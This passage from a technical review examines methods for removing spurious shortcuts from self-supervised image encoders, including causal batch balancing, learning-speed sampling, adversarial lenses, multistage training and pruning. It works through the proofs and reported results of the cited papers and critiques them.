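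| $C$ and $\Phi$, with adjustment | 90.59 | 70.08 | 49.22 |

Within this design, the adjustment adds 34 points at a 10% match. The causal method's lead over weight averaging, which averages a network's weights from several points in training and uses no causal graph, is under 2 points. In another experiment, which used common words such as "and" as the cue, weight averaging scored 62.9 on Yelp reviews at a 10% match, compared with 58.4 for the causal method. The causal method moved slightly ahead on Amazon reviews when Yu and colleagues made the cue stronger.

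They describe the graph as a scaffold for designing the training objective, not as a literal account of how text arises. They also tested a way the method could fail. When both representations came from the fine-tuned network, the score at a 10% match fell to 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Like Mao and colleagues' method, theirs needs labels, so it corrects how an encoder is used after pretraining.

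### When pretrained features can serve for adjustment

Schulte and colleagues study a case where adjusting for learned features is on firmer ground. A doctor looks at a scan before choosing a treatment $T$, and the severity visible on the scan also affects the outcome $Y$. The scan $W$ therefore contains the confounder, and treatment and outcome are separate recorded variables. Adjusting for a pretrained network's features $Z$ instead of the whole scan gives the right average effect only if

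$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t,Z]\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t,W]\big]$$

for both treatment options. The features may lose information about the scan, but not in a way that changes these averages. Overlap has to hold as well, so no scan's features may make one treatment certain.

The usual estimation approach fits one model of the outcome and another of the choice of treatment, and it also requires both to improve fast enough as data accumulate. Methods that assume only a few features matter can fail, because rotating the features spreads the relevant information over many of them. Schulte and colleagues tested this with pretrained features of 50,000 film reviews, using simulated treatments and outcomes that both depended on the review's sentiment. Ordinary linear models gave unbiased estimates when they modelled both treatment and outcome. The lasso, which sets many coefficients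 to zero, and random forests, which split on one feature at a time, gave strongly biased estimates. The same pattern appeared with chest X-rays.

Pretraining can help. With 500 X-rays, adjustment based on pretrained features was unbiased, while networks trained from scratch on the same images left a bias. But a contrastive encoder that has suppressed the signs of severity would fail the condition on $Z$, however well it did on another task. Checking a stand-in for a confounder therefore means testing whether it retains that confounder, which requires measurements of the confounder in at least some cases.

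## Balancing mini-batches to break the link with the spurious factor

ICL-MSR reweights the features of the photographs in each batch. In 2025, Qiang and colleagues instead changed which photographs share a batch, aiming to make the backgrounds in each batch look randomly assigned. The idea comes from supervised learning, where class labels make it easier to carry out.

### Matching with class labels

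*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) explains the idea with cows and camels. For each cow on grass in a batch, the sampler looks for a camel on grass, and for each camel, a cow with the same background. The background then doesn't predict the animal, so the classifier has to rely on the animals themselves.

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, supply a theory for this kind of matching. In their model, the label $Y$ and an unobserved factor $Z$, such as colour or drawing style, together produce the image. The link between $Y$ and $Z$ varies between environments, which are sources of data such as photographs and sketches. For each training image, the sampler adds $a$ images with other labels and the most similar $Z$. With $m$ labels and exact matches, the labels in the resulting batches follow

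$$\hat p(Y\mid Z)=\frac{a+(m-1-a)\,p(Y\mid Z)}{(a+1)(m-1)}$$

If $a=m-1$, so that each image is matched with one from every other class, the label probabilities no longer depend on the original $p(Y\mid Z)$, and every label has probability $1/m$. With fewer matches, some of the link between $Y$ and $Z$ remains. Suppose there are ten digits and 90% of red images show a 7. Four matches per image reduce that share to about 19%, while full balance would reduce it to 10%. Wang and colleagues still chose four matches in their ten-class test, because a larger $a$ produces poorer matches.

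On Colored MNIST with reversed colours, balancing raised the accuracy of an ordinary classifier from 10.0% to 37.6%. Adding CORAL, a method that aligns the features of different environments, raised it to 57.2%, still below the 75% that a classifier could reach using shape alone. The gains on photographs and drawings were much smaller. Average accuracy over the seven datasets of DomainBed, a standard benchmark for shifts between training and test data, rose from 66.6% to 68.2%, and about three-quarters of that gain came from Colored MNIST. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of classes and sources, which limits how much of $Z$ their method can recover.

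### The post-intervention distribution

Self-supervised training has no class labels, so Qiang and colleagues use the anchors in their place and treat each batch as its own classification task. In their graph, the anchor $x^{\text{label}}$ and an unobserved factor $s$ produce the positive view $x^+$, and the link between $s$ and the anchor varies from batch to batch. They define a post-intervention distribution (PID) as one in which that link is absent:

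$$p(x^+,x^{\text{label}},s)=p(x^+\mid x^{\text{label}},s)\;p(x^{\text{label}})\;p(s)$$

The first factor describes how the anchor and $s$ produce a view, and it is the same in every environment. The last factor is $p(s)$, whereas in ordinary data it would be $p(s\mid x^{\text{label}})$. If the anchor stands for the bird and $s$ for the background, a PID is the distribution the naturalist would get by pasting a randomly chosen background behind each bird.

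Their main theorem is that a model trained on a PID has the lowest worst-case risk across all environments, meaning all the ways in which $s$ and the anchor might be linked. Risk here is the loss from predicting the anchor from the view, $-\log p(x^{\text{label}}\mid x^+)$. The proof, which closely follows the one by Wang and colleagues, first shows that the PID model's loss is at most that of random guessing in every environment, because the difference is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. It then assumes that any model trained where $s$ and the anchor are linked does worse than guessing in some other environment. The comparison covers only models that are optimal for some environment, so other models could still have a lower worst-case risk.

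To illustrate the theorem, suppose a view always shows the background clearly but shows the bird well enough to identify it correctly only 80% of the time, and bird and background match in 90% of the training data. The best predictor on this data follows the background and is right 90% of the time, but its accuracy drops to 10% in an environment where bird and background match only 10% of the time. A predictor trained on a PID ignores the background and is right 80% of the time in both environments.

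This robustness comes with a 10-point drop in the familiar environment. Minimising the worst-case loss only sets an upper limit on the loss in each environment, although Qiang and colleagues write that it also minimises each of those losses.

### If the view reveals everything

Suppose the view always identifies the bird. As long as every combination of bird and background occurs in training, the best predictor is always right in every environment, however bird and background correlate. It does no worse than guessing in any environment, so the proof's assumption fails. Balancing would not change the best predictor.

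The theorem of Qiang and colleagues depends on noise, because they assume that only noise keeps the view from revealing both the anchor and $s$. Without it, there is no difference between environments for balancing to remove. Their analysis of a two-class case supports this, since the best model ignores $s$ when the pairs are easy to tell apart. The proof also requires bird and background to be independent given the view, so the noise must blur them separately.

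An encoder can still learn shortcuts from clear views if it has too few dimensions or learns the easy feature first. A theorem about best predictors doesn't cover these cases, because the encoder hasn't reached the best predictor.

Predicting anchors is also a different task from naming birds. Qiang and colleagues address this by treating the downstream task as another draw from the distribution of training tasks. But two photographs of gulls belong to different classes in every training task and to the same class in the downstream one, so low risk on the training tasks does not guarantee that a linear probe can group them.

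### Inferring the factor and matching on it

The method needs a value of $s$ for every pair, and nobody has labelled it. Qiang and colleagues train a variational autoencoder to infer it. One network, $q$, takes both views and outputs a distribution over $s$. A second network reconstructs the positive from $s$ and the anchor. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x^+\mid s,x^{\text{label}})\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s\mid x^+,x^{\text{label}})\,\|\,p(s\mid x^{\text{label}})\big)-\alpha\sum_{i,j}A_i\cdot A_j$$

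The first term rewards good reconstruction, and the second keeps $s$ close to the value predicted from the anchor alone. The third discourages overlap between the columns of a matrix $A$ used in $p(s\mid x^{\text{label}})$, so that the parts of $s$ do not duplicate one another.

The matching step uses propensity scores, which come from medical statistics. A patient's propensity score is the probability of receiving a treatment, given characteristics such as age. Comparing treated and untreated patients with equal scores imitates a randomised trial, at least for the characteristics that went into the score. Here the anchor plays the part of the treatment and $s$ that of the patient's characteristics. With $D$ training pairs, the score is a list of $D$ probabilities, one for each anchor:

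$$p(x_j^{\text{label}}\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid x_j^{\text{label}})}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}p(s\mid x_i^{\text{label}})}$$

The algorithm builds a batch as follows:

1. Draw one pair at random, sample its $s$ from the trained network, and compute its score.
2. Find the unused pair whose score is closest, using a measure of distance between distributions, and add it.
3. Repeat the second step until the batch has $a$ matches.

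Everything else in the training procedure stays the same, including the loss and its settings.

The computation needed to build one batch grows with the square of the dataset's size. For ImageNet's 1.2 million images, each score has 1.2 million entries, and storing all the scores at four bytes per entry would take about 5.8 terabytes. The supervised method also scales quadratically, and Wang and colleagues suggest matching before training starts or using a faster search. They also note that the unobserved factor is itself valid to match on, so comparing the short vectors $s$ directly would avoid the long scores, with no loss in principle.

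### Four photographs

Suppose the dataset has four photographs, one for each combination of bird and background, and the trained model assigns the value "water" with probability 0.9 to anchors that show water and 0.1 to those that show land. For simplicity, let the sampled value be correct for each photograph:

| Photograph | Sampled $s$ | Score for photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Waterbird, water | water | 0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 |
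| 2. Waterbird, land | land | 0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 |
| 3. Landbird, water | water | 0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 |
| 4. Landbird, land | land | 0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 |

Suppose each batch holds two photographs and the first is photograph 1. A random sampler is equally likely to add any of the other three, while the matching algorithm always adds photograph 3, which has the same score as photograph 1.

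In a simple example, one encoder encodes only the background and another encodes only the bird. Similarity is 1 where the feature matches and 0 where it does not, the temperature is 0.5, and the other photograph supplies one negative. An encoder that can tell the two photographs apart has an InfoNCE loss of 0.13, and one that cannot has a loss of 0.69. With random batches, both encoders have an average loss of 0.32, because each fails to distinguish a photograph from one of its three possible partners. With matched batches, the background encoder's loss is 0.69 and the bird encoder's is 0.13.

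The same arithmetic can have the opposite of the intended effect. If the latent variable had captured the bird, photograph 1 would match photograph 2, and training would favour the background.

### What the latent variable is likely to capture

The objective does not require $s$ to be the background. In the supervised method, the decoder receives only a class label, so $Z$ has to supply everything else about the image. In the reconstructions Wang and colleagues show, changing the label leaves the colour unchanged, as intended.

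The decoder in Qiang and colleagues' method receives another view of the same photograph, which usually already shows the background. It does not receive information about how the two views differ, such as in crop position or colour distortion, so the latent variable could mostly describe the augmentation. Matching would then group photographs with similar crops, regardless of their backgrounds.

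The problem is worse in the masked autoencoder because the anchor is the complete original image, so the decoder needs only the positions of the hidden patches.

A theorem in the paper states that the data determine the model's parameters up to an invertible linear transformation. It requires, among other conditions, enough distinct combinations of anchor and environment. Qiang and colleagues argue that this is easy to satisfy because every image is its own anchor, but having many anchors does not supply the missing combinations. In the supervised setting, a digit class occurs in many colours, whereas a particular photograph has only one background, and augmenting it changes the crop and colours but never the place. If $s$ is the background, the assumption that every value of $s$ has a positive probability for every anchor is therefore false. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that they do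 not prove that the model finds the spurious factor, and that identifying this factor rests on a strong assumption about the form of $p(s\mid x^{\text{label}})$.

It is also unclear how the implementation matches the formulas, where the parameters of $p(s\mid x^{\text{label}})$ depend on the anchor. The paper describes a network that computes these parameters from the average of a batch, or of the whole dataset when it computes scores. If that average were the only input, every anchor would give the same distribution over $s$, so all scores would be equal and any pair would match any other.

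### Independence within a batch

Even with a correct $s$, it is unclear that matching produces a PID. Qiang and colleagues state that it does if every match is exact. Their proof arrives at

$$\hat p(x^{\text{label}}\mid s)=p(x^{\text{label}}\mid s)$$

where the left side describes the matched data and the right side the original data. This equation shows that matching has preserved the link between anchor and $s$. Independence would require the right side to be the same for every $s$.

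The supervised proof relies on each batch including a match from every other class. When every image is its own class, each batch would have to contain the whole dataset, including the photographs whose backgrounds do not match.

The paper's appendix gives a better explanation. If all the photographs in a batch share one score, then $s$ and the anchor are independent within that batch. This holds in the example with four photographs because both photographs in the batch show water, so the background doesn't vary. Across batches the link remains, because photograph 1 still never appears on land. But for SimCLR, independence within a batch matters more, because its loss compares only images in the same batch.

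But using the same background throughout a batch does not balance the types of bird. In the naturalist's collection, a sampler that matches only on the background will produce water batches that are 82% waterbirds and land batches that are 82% landbirds. A supervised sampler would bring both figures to 50%, because it picks a different type of bird each time.

This imbalance can harm the feature that the designer wants. Robinson and colleagues' theorem on features that are constant within a batch implies that an encoder keeps no information about the background if it minimises the contrastive loss on batches that each have a single background. But the type of bird predicts the background correctly 82% of the time, so vectors that revealed the bird perfectly would also reveal something about the background. To reach the minimum, the encoder therefore has to lose some information about the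 bird too. This problem does not appear in the example with four photographs because they contain each combination of bird and background once.

### Harder negatives

Photographs with the same background are hard negatives for any encoder that relies on backgrounds. Robinson and colleagues' theorem therefore predicts, without any causal graph, that an encoder trained on batches of such photographs will discard background information. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an existing technique in which all images in a batch have the same value of a known attribute, such as gender, so that the encoder learns less about it. If $s$ correctly represented the background, the matching algorithm would do almost the same thing.

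So the gains could come from harder negatives in general. Picking each batch's images by their similarity in the encoder's own features, at the same batch size and without the latent variable model, would help test this, but Qiang and colleagues do not report such a control. They do rule out that SimCLR merely benefits from the variational autoencoder's training. On ImageNet-100, the autoencoder's features gave 35.4% accuracy. SimCLR reached 68.7% when its training started from the autoencoder's weights, 70.2% without them and 73.3% with matched batches.

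Harder negatives cannot explain gains for methods that have no negatives. Qiang and colleagues similarly write that their causal argument, backdoor adjustment, can explain why view matching improves but cannot explain an improvement in a masked autoencoder, which has to encode the background to reconstruct it. They offer the minimax theorem to explain both. But the risk in that theorem is the error in predicting the anchor, and a masked autoencoder's anchor is the original picture, including the background, so an encoder that dropped the background would increase this risk.

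MAE computes a separate loss for each image and averages the results, and BYOL compares only views of the same image. If each image appears equally often, regrouping the images therefore leaves the average loss over the dataset unchanged. Regrouping can still have smaller effects on training, because it changes the order of the updates and which images BYOL's batch normalisation mixes information between. A nearest-match search may also pick some images far more often than others, which would change the effective training set. None of these effects makes the background independent of the anchor. If the gains for MAE are real, something other than balance within batches probably caused them.

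### The reported gains

Qiang and colleagues tested their sampler on many tasks. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the tests that involve a shift, and for ImageNet, which does not:

| Test | Encoder | Random batches | Matched batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | SimCLR | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | SimCLR | 19.2 | 24.9 |
| Waterbirds, average | MAE | 74.9 | 77.2 |
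| Waterbirds, worst group | MAE | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| Colored MNIST, ten digits | SimCLR | 12.7 | 23.5 |
| Colored MNIST, ten digits | MAE | 15.1 | 24.9 |
| PACS, unseen paintings | SimCLR | 74.3 | 79.2 |
| PACS, unseen paintings | BYOL | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 epochs | SimCLR | 70.45 | 73.66 |
| ImageNet | MAE | 84.9 | 86.4 |

The results all improve, but the shortcuts remain. Accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds is 24.9%, while random guessing would get 50%, so the classifier evidently still follows the background for most birds in that group. On Colored MNIST, SimCLR's accuracy nearly doubles but stays within 14 points of the 10% expected from guessing.

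On PACS, balancing helped SimCLR most on the style absent from training, as one would hope. SimCLR gained 4.9 points on paintings, the absent style, and between 1.6 and 2.9 points on photographs, sketches and cartoons. Qiang and colleagues held out only paintings, however, which may be a favourable choice. When Wang and colleagues held out each of the four styles in turn, balancing raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy on paintings from 84.7% to 87.9% but slightly lowered it on the other three. On OfficeHome, which has four styles of household and office objects, SimCLR improved in all 12 transfers from one style to another, by 2.9 points on average.

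Some of the printed figures are wrong. The averages for PACS do not match the four columns beside them:

| Method | Printed average | Average of the four columns |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| SimCLR, matched batches | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| BYOL | 74.2 | 78.9 |
| BYOL, matched batches | 78.9 | 81.7 |

Recalculating reduces the average gain from 4.3 to 2.9 points for SimCLR and from 4.7 to 2.8 for BYOL.

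Another table covers fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels after 200 epochs of pretraining. As printed, matched batches lower BYOL's accuracy from 54.8% to 46.5% and raise MoCo's from 43.8% to 57.4%. The two matched-batch rows are almost certainly swapped. Switching them back gives gains of 2.6 points for BYOL and 2.7 for MoCo, close to the 2.6 and 1.6 points reported after 1,000 epochs.

On ImageNet, where there is no shift, matched batches improved SimCLR by 3.2 points, more than half of its gain on the worst group of Waterbirds. As with ICL-MSR, a method that only removed backgrounds should gain little without a shift, or even lose accuracy. Matched batches may therefore make pretraining more effective in general, and the improvement under shift may be one result of that. The tables for shifted data don't include the spread across runs, and no independent replication appears to have been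 published.

### Sampling by learning speed

Zhu and colleagues also change the sampling, but without a graph or a latent variable model. They base their method on how SimCLR trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which most images of a class have the same kind of corruption, such as a certain type of noise, and the rest have a random one. The two views of an image became similar sooner when the image had the usual corruption for its class. Images whose views take longer to become similar are therefore more likely to be the exceptions, which could teach the encoder to separate object from corruption.

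Their method, learning-speed-aware SSL (LA-SSL), draws slow images more often. After each pass over the data, it measures the similarity between the two views of each image and updates a running average $s_i$ (here a speed, unrelated to the latent factor above). It then gives the image the weight

$$h(s_i)=\max\big(0,\;s^*-\gamma(s_i-s^*)\big)$$

and draws images with probabilities proportional to these weights. The threshold $s^*$ is a low percentile of all the speeds, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With a threshold of 0.6 and $\gamma=2$, an image at 0.5 has a weight of 0.8, an image at 0.8 has a weight of 0.2, and the sampler skips images at 0.9 or above until their average falls. The weights take effect only after a warm-up period, since early similarities are mostly random.

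Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the same biased data as the encoders and tested them on images with random corruptions. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Training images that follow the rule | SimCLR | SimCLR with LA-SSL |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44.08 | 48.02 |
| 98% | 36.60 | 40.49 |
| 99% | 29.74 | 31.55 |
| 99.5% | 22.99 | 24.17 |

The gain shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.2 as exceptions become rarer, presumably because drawing the same few images more often adds little variety. At the 95% level, the gain was 1.9 points for DINO, 3.7 for Barlow Twins, and 2.8 for SimSiam, another method without negatives.

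The results on real data are positive but small. In CelebA, only 2% of the men have blond hair, compared with 24% of the women. The classifier found 38.9% of the blond men, up from 37.2%, and its precision for men rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. In MIMIC-CXR, a large set of chest X-rays, older patients are less likely to have a scan without findings. The classifier found 34.8% of such scans among the oldest patients, up from 31.6%. When Zhu and colleagues added a second correlation by removing 90% of the male patients without findings from the training data, balancing improved precision for both men and the oldest patients.

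They left out Waterbirds because they considered it too small for pretraining. Its small size may also partly explain the low scores that Qiang and colleagues report on it.

LA-SSL has a clear advantage over matching because it changes how often each image appears, so it can alter the average loss of methods that never compare images within a batch. For MAE, one such method, Zhu and colleagues measured learning speed as the similarity between the features of two differently masked copies of an image. Blond men again received higher sampling probabilities than blond women, and hair classification for men improved.

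LA-SSL's weakness is its use of learning speed as a proxy. An image can also be slow to learn because it is blurred, cluttered or unlike the rest of the collection, and LA-SSL would still sample it more often. Changing the sampling frequencies also does not guarantee a better encoder, since resampling by known groups often fails to help. Qiang and colleagues cite LA-SSL but do not compare their sampler with it, so it is unclear whether inferring a spurious factor works better than identifying the images an encoder is slow to learn.

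## Removing shortcuts without a causal graph

Sampling by learning speed is one of many ways to remove shortcuts without a causal graph. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) sorts these methods by whether they change the data, the training or an already trained model. The main ones for self-supervised encoders edit the images, add a second task, train several encoders in turn or prune the network. A causal method must outperform these to justify requiring a graph.

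### Making easy features unreliable

Researchers found shortcuts such as chromatic aberration one at a time, often by surprise. Minderer and colleagues automated the search with a small network, the lens, which edits each image before the encoder receives it. The encoder trains to solve the pretext task, and the lens trains to make it fail while changing the image as little as possible. In the simplest version, the lens minimises

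$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretext}}+\lambda\sum_i\|x_i-L(x_i)\|^2$$

where $L(x_i)$ is the edited image and $\lambda$ sets the price of a change. After training, the classifier receives the encoder's features for both the original and the edited image, so editing cannot lose information that the original still provides.

Minderer and colleagues assume that the features an encoder exploits first are also the easiest to destroy with an adversary, which they call a lens. This assumption held for an artificial arrow that revealed each image's rotation. The lens erased the arrow, and accuracy at identifying objects rose from 17.8% to 76.8%, close to the 81.8% for clean images. On ImageNet, the lens improved results for four older pretext tasks by 1.8 to 3.7 points. A standard attack that shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss improved results by 1.0 to 2.1 points, so part of the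 benefit doesn't depend on the lens.

With the lens, SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy stayed below the original 68.9% at every setting. The lens mostly faded colours and blurred fine detail, which SimCLR's own augmentations already do. It did raise SimCLR's average score on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks from 48.8 to 51.5, although the score on natural photographs fell slightly.

Robinson and colleagues make the contrastive task harder by changing feature vectors instead of images. Their implicit feature modification moves the positive's vector away from the anchor by a distance $\varepsilon$ and each negative's vector toward it by the same distance. This lowers the positive's similarity $s_0$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises each negative's similarity $s_k$ by $\varepsilon$:

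$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(s_0-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_0-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{(s_k+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

With a similarity of 0.9 for the positive and 0.1 for each of three negatives, and a temperature of 0.5, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.64. Training minimises the average of the ordinary and modified losses. The hope is that a feature that barely separated the positive from the negatives will no longer be enough, so the encoder will have to learn another.

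The formula doesn't single out any feature, though. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\varepsilon/\tau}$ shows that the modified loss is the ordinary one with each negative weighted by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$, or about 1.5 in this example. As the number of negatives goes to infinity, this weighting adds only a constant to the loss. Robinson and colleagues' theorem therefore still applies, so an encoder can minimize the loss while suppressing a feature. Any benefit has to come from finite batches or the course of training.

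The modification has some benefit in practice. On Trifeature, it improved the encoder's features for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested, whereas changing the temperature alone had improved one feature at the expense of another. On ImageNet-100, it raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, a regression could predict 0.62 of the variation in a breathing-test result, up from 0.57.

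### Augmentations that sometimes destroy the label

Tian and colleagues argued that good views keep the information a downstream task needs. Tamkin and colleagues reply that common practice doesn't follow this rule. Converting every image to greyscale would make an encoder ignore colour, but designers usually shift the hue at random instead. Repeated brightness shifts eventually turn any picture black, so an encoder completely invariant to them would give all pictures the same vector.

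*Feature Dropout: Revisiting the Role of Augmentations in Contrastive Learning* proposes that augmentations work like dropout for features. If a feature is sometimes missing, the encoder has to learn others, but it can still learn that feature if it is present often enough. A second network, the viewmaker, is trained to make the contrastive task harder, much like the lens. It also takes random noise as input, so it can obscure a digit in one view and leave it readable in the next. A budget limits the average change per pixel to 5% of the brightness range.

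In Tamkin and colleagues' audio test, a voice speaks a digit over noise from a café, machinery or traffic. With the usual augmentation, which masks parts of the sound spectrum, accuracy on the digit was 97.0% for speech alone and 10.1% with the noise added. With the viewmaker, accuracy on the digit in noise was 60.8%, and accuracy on the type of noise rose from 47.2% to 97.0%. Tamkin and colleagues also prove, for a linear model, that adding noise to a partly learned feature makes the next training step learn the other features better if the weights are small and the other features are not yet well learned. All four of their datasets are artificial overlays.

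These results are consistent with von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem that an encoder discards whatever sometimes changes between views. The theorem applies only to encoders with no more dimensions than the content needs, and the encoders that Tamkin and colleagues tested probably had many more.

### Keeping what contrastive training discards

Li and colleagues keep the shortcut and train the encoder to learn the rest of the image as well. Their method, predictive contrastive learning, adds the task of filling in missing regions. It raised digit accuracy on Colorful-Moving-MNIST to 88.3%, while background accuracy was 46.5%, slightly below SimCLR's 47.3%. On FairFace, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 50.0% on age and from 78.1% to 87.2% on gender, and fell by half a percentage point on ethnicity.

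The extra task helps most when the augmentations don't remove a shortcut. With all the usual augmentations, the method scored 71.0% on ImageNet and MoCo scored 71.1%. With cropping alone, the method scored 64.1% and MoCo scored 59.0%. Fine-tuning the encoder also removes most of the difference. After fine-tuning, SimCLR identified the digits 92.4% of the time and the method did so 93.3% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may keep information that no later task needs.

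The way an extra task is added to training can matter. Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke (2022), in *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval*, trained encoders to match photographs with captions. Reconstructing the caption word by word did not help, and they note that a good language model can predict many words without using the caption's vector. Reconstructing a summary vector produced by a separate sentence encoder reduced feature suppression when it was added as a constraint, but not when it was added as an ordinary second loss. Under the constraint, training minimised the contrastive loss while keeping the reconstruction error below a set bound.

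Zhang and colleagues instead train several encoders in sequence. They train the first normally and cluster the images by its features. They then train the second using only negatives from the anchor's own cluster. If the first encoder used colour, these negatives share the anchor's colour, so the second encoder needs another feature to distinguish them from the anchor. Later stages split the clusters further. Robinson and colleagues' theorem implies that each new encoder may lose what the earlier ones learned, so the final representation joins the features from all stages.

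Zhang and colleagues compared this multistage method with the two adversarial ones, using SimCLR as the base for all three. Linear-probe accuracies in per cent include:

| Feature | SimCLR | Implicit feature modification | Feature dropout | Multistage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, shape | 81 | 99 | 75 | 100 |
| Trifeature, colour | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 object beside a digit | 29 | 11 | 78 | 87 |
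| Digit beside the object | 98 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| CelebA, smiling | 75 | 70 | 89 | 79 |

Implicit feature modification recovered shape but not the CIFAR-10 objects, while feature dropout recovered the objects with somewhat worse results on the digits. The multistage method had an advantage because it combined three encoders, each trained for 200 passes over the data. Three ordinary SimCLR encoders would be a fairer comparison, but they would probably all favour the digit, so the wider combined representation alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 58 points.

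With only two clusters per stage, the objects stayed suppressed through stage 4, and accuracy on them jumped at stage 5. This is consistent with the number of groups, since three two-way splits make at most eight, too few to separate ten digits, while four make up to sixteen. But each cluster must contain enough images to fill a batch. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, batches of 4,096 and ten clusters per stage, two rounds of clustering are feasible, giving 100 groups, but three would give 1,000, which is too many.

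The multistage method also resembles the sampler of Qiang and colleagues, which fills a batch with images that share an inferred spurious factor. But Zhang and colleagues get their groups from the encoder's own features, without a latent variable model or propensity scores. The two papers use different tests, so their results don't show which way of grouping works better.

Three further stages applied to CLIP raised its average accuracy on the MMVP benchmark from 20.0% to 32.6%. But accuracy on orientation and direction, the category that includes the rabbits facing left and right, fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. All the category scores are multiples of one-fifteenth, so the drop was probably from four correct answers out of 15 to one.

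### Resampling by known groups

Suppose someone knows the spurious attribute of every training image. The obvious remedy is to balance the groups before pretraining. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with SimSiam in three ways. They matched the group proportions of the validation data, cut every group down to the size of the smallest, or repeated images from small groups until all were equal. Each time, they trained the final linear classifier on balanced labels, so that any remaining weakness would come from the encoder. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

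| Dataset | Original data | Matched to validation | Groups cut down | Small groups repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 80.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 24.1 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 |

Every strategy made results worse on two of the five datasets, Colored MNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10. In Spurious CIFAR-10, the colour of lines drawn on each picture correlates with the picture's class.

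Balancing the groups by resampling changes more than the correlation. Downsampling discards images, and upsampling repeats images without adding variety. On Spurious CIFAR-10, average accuracy also fell, from 75.0% to 53.1% with downsampling and 57.4% with upsampling, so the features got worse in general. A dataset with equal groups and as many distinct images as before might do better. But resampling a biased dataset cannot produce one, even when the groups are known perfectly, and a sampler that has to infer the groups has less information to work with.

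### Pruning the late layers

Hamidieh and colleagues then changed the encoder rather than the data. Their method, LateTVG, keeps a second copy of the encoder with the smallest weights in the last few layers set to zero. One view of an image goes through the full encoder and the other through the pruned copy, and training makes the two outputs more similar. This makes the encoder depend less on what the pruned weights contributed. The method refreshes the pruned copy after each pass over the data and adds little computation.

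The reasoning behind this is indirect. Work on supervised networks had found that pruning hurts rare examples more than common ones. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the pruned copy "forgets" minority images, which raises the loss on them and makes training give them more weight. Worst-group accuracies in per cent, for the best pruning setting, were:

| Dataset | SimCLR | With LateTVG | SimSiam | With LateTVG |
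|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 76.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 83.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 81.7 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| MetaShift | 45.5 | 59.3 | 42.3 | 79.6 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 36.5 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 61.4 |
| Waterbirds | 43.8 | 55.4 | 48.3 | 56.3 |

The largest gain, on MetaShift with SimSiam, is probably an error. Hamidieh and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy above that encoder's average of 70.1%, which is impossible. Colored MNIST has the same problem, with 83.1% on the worst group and 80.6% on average. They also report the mean over the five best pruning settings, which is 60.3% for MetaShift. By that measure, LateTVG gains 18 points on MetaShift, 11 on Spurious CIFAR-10, and about 4 each on CelebA and Waterbirds, and loses 3.5 on Colored MNIST. Choosing the best setting by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, although pretraining does not.

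It is also unclear whether the encoder relies less on backgrounds. In one test, Hamidieh and colleagues greyed out the object in photographs from 15 ImageNet classes with strong background cues. Ordinary SimSiam's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 61.6%. LateTVG scored lower than SimSiam on the greyed-out photographs, which they take as a sign that it uses the background less. But it also scored lower on the intact photographs, and the gap between its intact and greyed-out scores stayed at about 18 points for all four pruning settings.

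On Waterbirds, pretraining on a larger dataset helped far more than pruning. A SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet scored 79.3% on the worst group, compared with 56.3% for LateTVG trained on Waterbirds alone. The comparison is not fair, because ImageNet resembles the test photographs and the SimSiam encoder was larger, but pretraining on ImageNet is still a simple alternative that a designer would try first.

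### Changing the style or the background

Masked autoencoders can pick up shortcuts too. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) trained one on ImageNet-100 and tested it at intervals during training on ordinary photographs and on copies with altered textures and colours. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs kept rising, while accuracy on the altered copies peaked midway and then declined. Fu and colleagues conclude that the encoder unlearns robust features. The decline could also mean that texture became more prominent in the features while information about shape remained.

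Their remedy, HyGDL, varies the style of the input during training. For each photograph, it makes a restyled copy and encodes both. The average of the two vectors, scaled to length 1, gives a content direction $v$, and any feature vector $z$ then splits into

$$c=\langle z,v\rangle\,v,\qquad s=z-c$$

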